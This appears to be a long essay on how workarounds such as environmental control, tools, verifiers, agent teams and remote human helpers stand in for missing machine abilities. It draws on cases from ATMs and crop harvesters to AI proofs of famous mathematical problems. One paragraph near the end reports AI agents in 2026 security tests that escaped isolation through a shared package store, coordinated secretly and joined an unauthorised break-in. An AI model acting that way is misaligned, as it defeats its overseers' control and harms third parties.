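Bank tellers counted out money, took deposits and checked customers' identities. The cash machine also counted out money, but it replaced the teller's judgement about identity with a card and a PIN. American banks installed their first machines around 1970 and many more from the mid-1990s.

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) reports that the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number in urban areas rose by 43%. If both figures cover the same years, they imply about 7% fewer tellers in urban branches, a far smaller fall than ATMs alone would have caused. Bessen found no fall nationwide. Deregulation had also made it easier for banks to open branches, so ATMs were not the only cause of the increase in branches. The remaining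 tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling services, particularly to small businesses.

The story became a standard reassurance about automation. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* noted that the United States had slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, even though customers could by then deposit cheques and pay bills by phone. An August 2026 Creators column, *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, retells the story of branch growth.

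The number of teller jobs has fallen a long way since then. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 in 2008 and roughly 350,000 in 2023. Mergers between banks also closed branches, so phones need not be the whole cause. Cash machines had made branch visits cheaper for the bank, but phones often removed the reason to visit, and they did not have to be any good at a teller's job to do so. Anyone forecasting the next twenty years from the years up to 2004 would have missed this because they would have assumed that customers would keep coming in.

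### Environmental control and enveloping

The economist David Autor uses the term "environmental control" for what the breeders and the shipping lines did. Engineers simplify a machine's surroundings until it no longer needs human flexibility. In Autor's example, robots fit windscreens in car factories, where each car arrives in the same position, but technicians replace broken windscreens because every damaged car is a little different. Cars also depend on environmental control, since they are nearly useless without smooth roads.

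Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, calls fitting the surroundings to the machine "enveloping". In robotics, an envelope is the space a robot can reach, and a dishwasher has its envelope built around it. Floridi argued that people had been enveloping the world for decades without fully realising it. He thought drones and driverless vehicles were moving around more easily because their surroundings suited them better, not because they had become intelligent. This was a fair description of the machines of 2011, but it is a weaker guide to language models, which can now handle a good deal of disorder.

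Aeroplanes are the favourite example of a machine that gets a result without copying nature. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, while the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. People usually leave out that an airliner needs a long, level runway, while a bird can land on a branch. Airliners therefore substitute for bird flight only between places with airports.

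Enveloping often burdens people other than the machine's owner, which makes the burden easy to overlook. Telephone callers learned to dial, and bank customers learned to remember a number. Floridi warned that people might end up adapting to their machines, in some cases because the machines would not work otherwise. Growers changed the tomatoes people ate by breeding a blocky fruit that would not roll off the harvester. UC Davis' *Remaking Tomatoes for Robotic Harvesters* records its nickname, the "square tomato". The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) links the harvester to a countermovement of small growers and local food advocates.

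### Crops that still needed hands

The harvester, the dial, the container and the cash machine are famous because they worked, so they cannot show how often such attempts succeed. A fairer sample would include everything that people tried to mechanise under the same pressure. The end of the bracero programme comes close to providing such a sample, because it threatened the supply of labour for many crops at once.

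Runsten and LeVeen compare hand labour in 26 Californian crops in 1963 and 1976. In ten of them, the hours per unit of output fell by half or more. In another ten, the hours fell by less than a tenth, and in six of those they did not fall at all. Lettuce growers cut their hours per unit by 56%, largely by giving steadier work and better pay to fewer, more productive workers rather than by mechanizing.

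The most useful comparisons are between crops of the same kind. Hand labour per unit fell by 79% for canning tomatoes and 46% for canning peaches, but did not change for fresh tomatoes or fresh peaches. The machine had the same abilities in both markets. Whether it could replace hand labour depended mostly on the quality that buyers demanded, since canneries can use bruised tomatoes that shoppers would reject.

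Martin's figures for the Center for Immigration Studies imply that picking blueberries by machine is more profitable than picking by hand only if the machine makes fewer than about three in ten berries unfit to sell fresh. Hand picking costs about 50 cents a pound and machine picking 20 cents or less. Farmers get about $2 a pound for fresh berries and less than $1 for berries sold for freezing. The machine therefore saves around 30 cents on every pound, but loses more than a dollar on each pound that can't be sold fresh as a result.

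Strawberries were harder still to pick by machine, because they are very fragile, ripen over a long season and grow on plants that have to survive each picking. A 1963 University of California publication said most large growers would probably give up without seasonal labour. By 1976 growers were producing 84% more strawberries than in 1963, with 80% more hours of hand labour. They had found other workers, made some of them sharecroppers and paid for research into plants with higher yields. Martin expected most strawberries to remain hand-picked for another decade, partly because the machines in development need farmers to train the plants over the edges of hardened rows so that the machines can find the fruit.

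The work of producing white asparagus went to lower-paid workers in Taiwan rather than to machines. The United States supplied 76% of West Germany's canned asparagus imports in 1964 and less than 1% in 1971, when Taiwan supplied 95%. Runsten and LeVeen think California might have mechanised the crop within a few years without this competition.

Experts did not foresee such a mixed result. Martin recalls a three-volume study for the US Department of Labor which concluded that most efforts to develop labour-saving farm machines would succeed, leaving no need for seasonal farm workers within a decade. Opponents of the machines also assumed they would succeed. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that a farm workers' union asked for a moratorium on such research while the University of California was developing a lettuce harvester. In 2024, iceberg lettuce growers were still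 hiring people to cut their crop. An earlier report from the Center for Immigration Studies gives part of the reason. Between 1980 and 1995, growers could find plenty of workers, many of them in the country illegally, so they had no need to change. A substitute has to beat the cheapest available alternative, so cheap labour can delay it for decades.

### Machine translation before and after 1966

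Early machine translation, by contrast, failed because people had to correct the computer's output, which used up the savings. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate some sixty Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. One of the organisers suggested that practical translation in important fields might be three to five years away. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, concluded that useful machine translation of general scientific text was not in prospect. US government funding then fell sharply.

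The demonstration had depended on environmental control, since its organisers chose the words and sentences. They could not restrict Soviet scientific papers to the same 250 words. The approach worked where the text was that predictable. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated weather forecasts from English into French. The forecasts used a small vocabulary and the same few phrases every day.

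Computers could not translate ordinary text well until they could handle ordinary language, which took until the 2010s. This case supports the view that workarounds hide a missing ability. The simplified version of the task made an impressive demonstration, but a forecaster who extrapolated from it to the whole task was wrong by half a century.

In the successful cases, someone could remove the difficult variation before the machine had to handle it. Hanna could change the tomato, AT&T could change the telephone and McLean could change the box. Buyers also accepted the result. Strawberry growers could change their plants only slowly and at great expense, and sellers of fresh fruit could not persuade shoppers to accept bruises. The translators had no control over the text. Before a new substitute exists, forecasters can ask whether anyone can remove the difficult variation and whether buyers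 will accept the result, which makes these questions more useful than the observation that aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

### How long each change took

| | Work began | First regular use | Spread | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato harvester | 1942 | About 1961 | 70% of California's canning crop by 1966, all by 1970 | Sorting; picking fresh tomatoes |
| Dial telephone | 1889 | 1890s at small companies, 1919 at AT&T | 60% of AT&T's telephones by 1940, all by 1978 | Long-distance, information and emergency calls |
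| Shipping container | Early 1950s | 1956 | Main routes between rich countries in the 1970s | Packing the boxes; outsize cargo |
| Cash machine | 1960s | About 1970 | Rapid growth from the mid-1990s | Advice and sales |

The tomato harvester took 28 years from the first breeding work to complete adoption, but almost all of the spread happened in the last six. Growers used machines for 1.3% of the crop in both 1962 and 1963, and a forecaster extrapolating from those years would have expected very little adoption. A political decision about migrant labour determined when growers switched. An observer in 1905 who knew of AT&T's disappointing trials could reasonably have listed the dial telephone among the failures. Any count of failures is therefore provisional, and strawberry machines, which count as one now, may not in twenty years.

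Feigenbaum and Gross's explanation for the long delays applies well beyond telephones. When a task is nearly self-contained, a machine can take it over without changes to the work around it, as washing machines did with hand laundering. When a task is tied to almost everything else a business does, as connecting calls was at AT&T, the business has to change its billing, buildings, staff and customers' habits before the machine is worth having. They cite fraud detection as a use of AI that fits into existing work, and shipping goods before customers order them as one that would need a whole new system.

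Companies can install software on computers they already own, which spares them the years AT&T spent rewiring exchanges and making new handsets, but not the years it spent finding out what else its operators had been doing. Automatic switches matched operators on speed and accuracy by about 1917, yet the last manual switchboard survived for another sixty years. To foresee that, a forecaster would also have had to know how many other jobs the operators did and how cheaply a small town could employ them.

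## Tools, automatic checking and teams of agents

Engineers automated telephone calls by changing what surrounded the switch, and developers can do much the same for a language model by giving it tools, checking its answers with a program, or having many copies work together. Unlike historians of the telephone, AI researchers can hold the model fixed, change only its surroundings and measure the difference.

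### Listing the moves and writing a program

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is easy to learn, but n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on this puzzle and three others. The models had to list every move. They could solve small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers supplied the method. The researchers took this as a sign of basic limits in the models' reasoning.

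In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen objected that the full list of moves for a large puzzle could be longer than the longest answer a model can give, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen discs, they did well.

As with Gemini's long sums, the request drew out a skill the models already had, and the computer running the program substituted for the ability to carry out 32,767 steps without a mistake. Apple's result still matters for long jobs that no program can do, such as those where an agent has to make a thousand judgements in a row, each depending on the one before.

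### What a tool is worth in training compute

A calculator that improves arithmetic is hard to compare with a browser that improves factual answers, because the tests use different scales. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses such improvements in terms of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model.

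1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score on a test.
2. Give the model the tool or scaffold and measure its new score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the addition would need to reach that new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer was a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3, a model 26 times its size, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so on those questions the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute. Teaching the model to use them took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

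| Addition to the model | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, relative to the plain model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | Same |
| Web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | Same |
| Retrieval of similar text | Over 43 on one dataset, less on others | Up to 1.1 times |
| Prompt to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
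| Agent scaffold with memory and retries | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
| Verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Most of the additions Davidson and colleagues studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. They based these estimates on other people's published results and had little confidence in any single figure. Not all the additions are substitutes. For example, a prompt to think step by step only elicits what the model can already do.

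These factors are large, but training compute was also growing fast. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more and better chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a factor of 5 equals about eight months of general progress and a factor of 20 about sixteen. A forecaster who ignored tools like these would have predicted progress on the tasks they help with roughly a year too late, a much smaller error than the seventy years in the telephone case.

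The gain is also narrower than the gain from training with 20 times the compute, which improves a model at nearly everything. A calculator improves only its arithmetic. Many of the additions worked only with models large enough to use them, so they could not replace training altogether. But they were cheap, and people other than the developer could make them, so Davidson and colleagues wanted safety rules to leave a margin for later improvements.

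### Four scaffolds around GPT-4

ARC Evals, since renamed METR, compared scaffolds directly by testing the same version of GPT-4 in four of them. Its researchers assembled 195 fairly easy tasks for agents, such as repairing a server, building a small website or finding facts online. The simplest scaffold let the model run commands and short programs. The most elaborate added a browser, a file editor and other aids, and had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, then picked the best one.

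The simplest scaffold completed 30% of the tasks and the most elaborate 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two popular outside scaffolds, AutoGPT and one built with LangChain, did noticeably worse than the simplest one. OpenAI's further training made a much larger difference. In the simplest scaffold, the raw GPT-4, which had only learned to continue text, completed 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions completed 30%. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

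The researchers had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and lacked full access to the weights, so better scaffolds may have been possible. Still, the result fits a pattern in which developers can train much of what a scaffold supplies, such as a reminder to plan or a fixed format for commands, into the next model. The prompt to think step by step was worth a factor of nine in the 2023 survey, and reasoning models now do this without the prompt. Such a scaffold provides an effect before the model has the ability itself, and adds little afterward. A calculator remains useful because running a program takes less compute and is less error-prone than having even a very good model multiply long numbers itself.

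### Three hundred tries and a checker

A model that is wrong 99 times in 100 is useless to someone who cannot tell which answer is right. It becomes useful once something else can tell. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, the tries are independent, and a perfect checker accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

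> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model succeeds with probability p = 0.01 on each independent try, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 tries. When p is small, reaching a 95% chance takes about 3/p tries, so a model that succeeds once in a million tries needs about three million. The checker substitutes for reliability by picking out the correct answer, so with enough tries the system nearly always finds it, even though the model rarely produces it on any one try.

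The assumptions are hard to meet. More tries don't help if p, the chance of success per try, is zero, and one model's tries are seldom independent because it tends to have the same blind spots each time. Suppose a model has a 2% chance per try on half of a set of problems and no chance on the other half. Its average chance is still 1%, but 300 tries at each problem will solve just under half of them, compared with 95% if it had a 1% chance on every problem.

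Errors in the checker matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are right, and the checker accepts all of them but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts 99 of the 9,900 wrong answers, so an accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right. For accepted answers to be 99% reliable, the checker could accept only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

A fallible checker can still be useful. The verifier in the survey by Davidson and colleagues was itself a trained model. It rated 100 candidate solutions and submitted the highest-rated one, which improved results as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would have.

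Checking each step of the work before starting the next also helps. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten. A complete attempt then succeeds about once in ten billion tries. If a checker confirms each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten tries per step, or a hundred in all. But somebody has to know which ten steps to aim for, and in mathematics this is often the hard part.

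Each check must also take little time and money. A program that runs in a second can check 300 attempts in five minutes, but checking the same number by clinical trial would require 300 trials.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics has an unusually good checker in Lean, a programming language for writing statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can confirm every step. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

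In September 2026 OpenAI published a Lean-checked solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. For about ninety years mathematicians had not known whether, according to these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, even when the fluid starts at rest and only a smooth force acts on it.

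OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, on 1 September, researchers set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The agents all ran on an unreleased model and could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers told some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. They also set easier problems, including a related question about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents answered in about 50 hours.

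This persuaded the researchers that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the new solution, and later shared the most useful ideas among the groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof roughly 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 more hours translating it into Lean and checking it.

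OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. That is too much for most purposes, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If it falls fourfold a year, the Navier–Stokes run would cost about $25,000 after four years.

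### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

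Someone reading a thousand lines an hour as a full-time job would need more than eight years to get through it. The people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it in a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they had to establish:

- The hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, is the one mathematicians mean. Experts in number theory had vetted the wording.
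- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
- Every step is valid. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also checked the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. A shortened proof of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, appeared on 25 November and also passed his checks.

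Lean thus substituted for referees, who would otherwise have had to follow the argument themselves. It could not substitute for the experts who vetted the statement, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement expresses what people meant. This vetting had already been done for a famous conjecture, but it may be most of the work when the statement is a specification for new software.

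### What the models had to do themselves

Both results depended on the models as well as the machinery around them, because the search was feasible only when the models proposed ideas with a reasonable chance of being right. A big enough blind search with a perfect checker would also find the answer eventually, but not in any practical amount of time. Lean would check random strings of symbols just as carefully, but p would be so small that 3/p tries would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. Blind search is therefore like Block's lookup table, which would work in principle but can't be built.

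In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean check came after the search, so for 88 hours the agents had to decide which partial results to trust and build on, running code where it helped. Making such decisions is a large part of a research mathematician's work.

The models therefore have the literal capability to find deep proofs, at least on some problems, and describing these results as a workaround for a missing talent would be misleading. The system around the models supplied reliability, refereeing and speed. It is hard to say how much the models and the system each contributed, because nobody has published a controlled comparison in which an older model gets the same 10,000 agents and the same budget. OpenAI cites a "step change in performance" of its new model as one reason for making the attempt.

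People also chose the problems, divided the possible answers among the groups, suggested the easier question that turned out to be the intermediate step, and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes.

### Good questions and understanding

In August 2026, before either result, the philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that proof is only one part of mathematics. He describes machines taking over numerical calculation, then the manipulation of formulas, and now proof. He places choosing questions and inventing new fields above proof. Probability theory, for example, gave people the concepts to ask questions that nobody could have stated before. Ord found very little evidence that AI systems could choose questions or invent fields.

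Ord treats finding interesting questions as a separate problem, again because of the size of the search. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but took statements as they came, would not reach a single well-known problem in geometry before the stars burnt out. People somehow go to the interesting questions without looking at the rest. No automatic checker can tell whether a question is deep, so repeated tries do not help much, and it is harder to train a model to find deep questions.

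Patel (2026), the podcaster who doubted that notes could replace learning, reverses Ord's observation in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He says one could equally say that AI systems have solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions. This is right as a point about forecasting, because anyone who thought a machine would need that ability before it could solve such a problem was mistaken.

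The machine lacked the ability to ask good questions, but people had already asked them. Riemann posed his question in 1859, and the Clay Institute's list collects questions that mathematicians had already judged worth asking. A stock of good questions substitutes for the ability to ask them, as long as it lasts and covers what people want to know. Mathematics has a large stock, unlike a field in which nobody has yet framed the important problems.

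Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, raised a different objection. They signed a declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calling the push by AI companies to solve famous problems harmful to the subject. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that a solution is only a tool and a proxy for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach until students could learn it.

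The famous problems were good milestones for forecasters because the only known way to get a proof was through a person who understood it. Lean and a strong model provided another way, so a proof no longer guarantees that someone understands it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark McBurnett also quotes. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explaining the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. The draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen further claims that it did not yet prove.

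Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains replies to the medallists. Timothy Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully digested. He compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their longitude without the expertise it once required. The comparison works for people who want to use a theorem. A number theorist whose results assumed the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption without knowing how the proof goes. The comparison is weaker for people who study mathematics to understand it, since satellite navigation doesn't help anyone learn to navigate.

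M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the aim but thinks the complaint comes a little late, because universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers. Doğan finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being good at producing papers.

Much of this dispute disappears once people specify which effect they mean. AI systems have already proved theorems, but by the end of November 2026 they had not led people to understand more mathematics. They could help with the explaining too, and Rubinstein's draft suggests that they already do.

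How well the method works outside mathematics will depend on how well its results can be checked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Many computer programs can be tested almost that definitively, although a program can pass all its tests and still not do what its users need. Mergers and school reforms are much harder to test, because their results take years to appear and nobody can run 300 of them and keep the best.

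### Patchwork AGI

Agents can also supply abilities that other agents lack. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no member could do so alone. One agent takes the request and divides it up, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results.

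Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), is a forerunner of this idea. Drexler argued that superintelligent capabilities were more likely to come from many services, each with a bounded task, than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues add that the best model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms will buy cheaper specialists and software to direct work among them. Shared standards for communication between agents make this easier. The researchers worry that nobody may notice when such a network becomes generally capable, since there is no single system to test. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across many fields.

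The financial report is a fairly easy case, though. The agent in charge has to identify what a good report contains, decide which agent should do each part, and detect when the parts do not fit together. The specialists lack these abilities. The same objection applied to Miessler's 319 narrow models. A team can substitute for breadth of skill only if one of its members, or a person, can manage it.

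*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) uses a small economic model to show when combining agents helps. In one example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A team's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills a and b, 2/(1/a + 1/b), which stays low if either skill is low. A coder alone scores 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and so does a writer. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 at both skills and scores 5.

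Six copies of the coder still average 9 and 1, and score 1.8. This is a problem for patchwork AGI, because copies of one AI model share its weaknesses. A thousand copies can divide up the work, but to make up for a skill they all lack, a network needs different models or agents with different tools.

The model of Imas and colleagues also treats coordination as a separate ability, which determines how large a team can usefully become. With their example numbers, output per member peaks at a team size of

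> 1.75/(1 − c) − 1,

where c is the team's average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a best size of 6, and 0.95 gives 34. At 1 or above the limit disappears and larger teams always do better. They call the formula a little ad hoc, and nobody has measured c for real agents. It does explain how a model can become far better at individual tasks without making large teams of agents any more worthwhile.

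### How well agents work together

Much of the evidence up to late 2026 is unfavorable to teams of agents. In one 2025 study cited by Imas and colleagues, teams of language models failed on 41 to 87% of tasks because agents misunderstood each other, lost information when handing over work, and checked results poorly. In another study they cite, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. Work from 2026 found that adding agents brought roughly half the gain of letting a single agent reason for longer. The 2025 figures come from older models, and a high failure rate is evidence against teams only if a single agent would have done better, which the planning study did test.

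Although 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, says in Patel's interview *Noam Brown* (2026) that the point of using so many was speed. A reasoning model does better the longer it thinks, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. A team thinks in parallel, which is much faster than one agent thinking for longer, but less efficient because no member has the whole context. If all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours, one agent working at the same pace would have needed about a century to write as much.

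On this account, the team of agents mainly substituted for time. According to Imas and colleagues, Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents and the rest to what a single agent can do over a long stretch. OpenAI's researchers also found that agents trained to work in teams easily slip into working alone. Ten thousand agents that mostly work alone are more like 10,000 attempts at a problem than a firm with 10,000 employees, and the formula for repeated attempts explains why they succeed. Brown's figure is one researcher's estimate, and he admits that the science of teams this large is not very good.

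Agents can sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers would grade them, and about 700 of the agents joined an unauthorised break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a failure of coordination because the agents did not do their assigned tasks. It was certainly a failure of control, but hundreds of agents also organised a joint operation without a manager or an approved channel, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they cannot coordinate at all.

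A network of agents that lacks a skill can also hire a person who has it. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make patchwork AGI trivial, since a system with enough human help can do anything that people can. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work while people did only narrow or physical jobs. In the Navier–Stokes search, by contrast, people chose the objectives and agents did nearly all the work.

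## People who supply what the machine lacks

Many systems depend on people for simpler tasks than choosing a mathematical problem, such as telling a self-driving car how to interpret an unusual road closure. A machine can also supply knowledge that a person lacks, allowing a beginner to complete work that used to require an expert.

When people help machines, the effect can arrive before the machine can do the whole job, but forecasting its size requires estimating how much human work remains. If a machine is helping a person instead, the forecaster needs to know whether that person can do the rest of the job.

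### Remote helpers for driverless vehicles

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how people remotely assist their self-driving vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its helpers can give a truck information or advice but cannot steer it. If they don't respond, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the motorway.

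Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, describes similar work in its reply. Its helpers check whether a car is clean or occupied, or suggest a path around an obstacle, and an exchange usually lasts seconds. The software keeps driving in the meantime and can reject the advice. It resolves most of its requests before a helper answers. Tesla's helpers have more control and, as a last resort, can drive a stuck car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

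Waymo's remote helpers therefore supply judgement about strange situations that can wait a few seconds, not the ability to drive. An answer that takes several seconds is useless to a car that has to brake for a child, so the software must already avoid collisions unaided. It must also detect when it is unsure and stay safe while it waits. Remote helpers could not have made up for software that drove badly. But anyone who expected driverless taxis to arrive only once software could handle every strange situation alone would have predicted too late a date.

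The latest published count of helpers, dated 17 February 2026, comes from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That ratio probably overstates how many moving cars each helper supports, because parked cars need little help. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, which would take 200,000 hours at an average of 20 miles an hour (an assumption, since Waymo gives no figure). Keeping 70 helpers on duty around the clock takes about 11,800 hours of work a week, so each hour of their time supported about 17 hours of driving. Helpers spent less than two minutes per ride, including the time they waited for requests. These figures exclude mechanics, cleaners and depot staff, and Waymo describes the helpers as a small part of the staff who support the fleet.

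Waymo has kept growing. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week in that state alone. Waymo has not published a newer count of helpers, so outsiders cannot tell whether their number grew as fast as the rides. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers intervene. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen substantially, but gave no figures.

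The same document describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it incorrect information. The companies had assured the senator that their software would ignore dangerous advice. Software can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is badly placed to judge a helper's answer to a question it could not settle itself.

### How many machines one person can support

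If one person can support n machines, each machine needs 1/n of a person's labour. Compared with a driver in every car, the share of driving labour that a company saves is

> 1 − 1/n.

With a safety driver in each car, n is 1 and the company saves no labour, however well the software drives. HumanProgress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule they have since relaxed. At that ratio a company saves two thirds of the labour, compared with 94% when n is 17 and 98% when n is 43.

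Early growth in n therefore has the most effect on the price of a ride, but later growth still reduces the number of people a large service must find. A million taxis on the road would need about 59,000 helpers on duty if n were 17, and about 23,000 if it were 43.

The number of machines one person can support, n, depends on how often each machine needs help and how long the help takes. If every car needs two minutes of help an hour, one person could support at most 30 cars. The practical figure is lower because requests tend to come at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars requested confirmation before crossing the dark junctions. Waymo later acknowledged that the requests had created a backlog and that the delays had added to congestion. A service that must work on such days has to employ more people than average demand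 requires, or make its cars less dependent on them.

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops are a more doubtful case. Customers take goods and leave without stopping at a till, while cameras and sensors record what they take. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India who watched and labelled video. It said they had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was 50 per 1,000. Amazon disputed both the number of workers and the description of their role. It said they mainly labelled video to train the software, and checked only the small minority of visits in which the software could not determine the purchases with confidence.

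In both accounts, shoppers could leave without queuing, but the accounts differ on how much labour the system saved. If checking a sale on video takes as long as ringing it up, reviewing 70% of sales would save only 30% of the cashiers' work, while reviewing 5% would save 95%. Lower wages in India could make even a 70% review rate profitable, but most of the work would then have moved abroad, as white asparagus growing moved from California to Taiwan.

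A count of 1,000 workers can't settle the dispute, because labelling can improve the software for every later sale, while reviewing corrects only one bill. The impact of any service with people behind it depends on whether their hours grow in step with its output. If they do, n stays fixed, and the service will affect jobs and prices about as much as an ordinary firm with a new kind of employee. Hidden workers aren't proof of failure, since Waymo's helpers were also largely unknown to the public, and each supports many cars.

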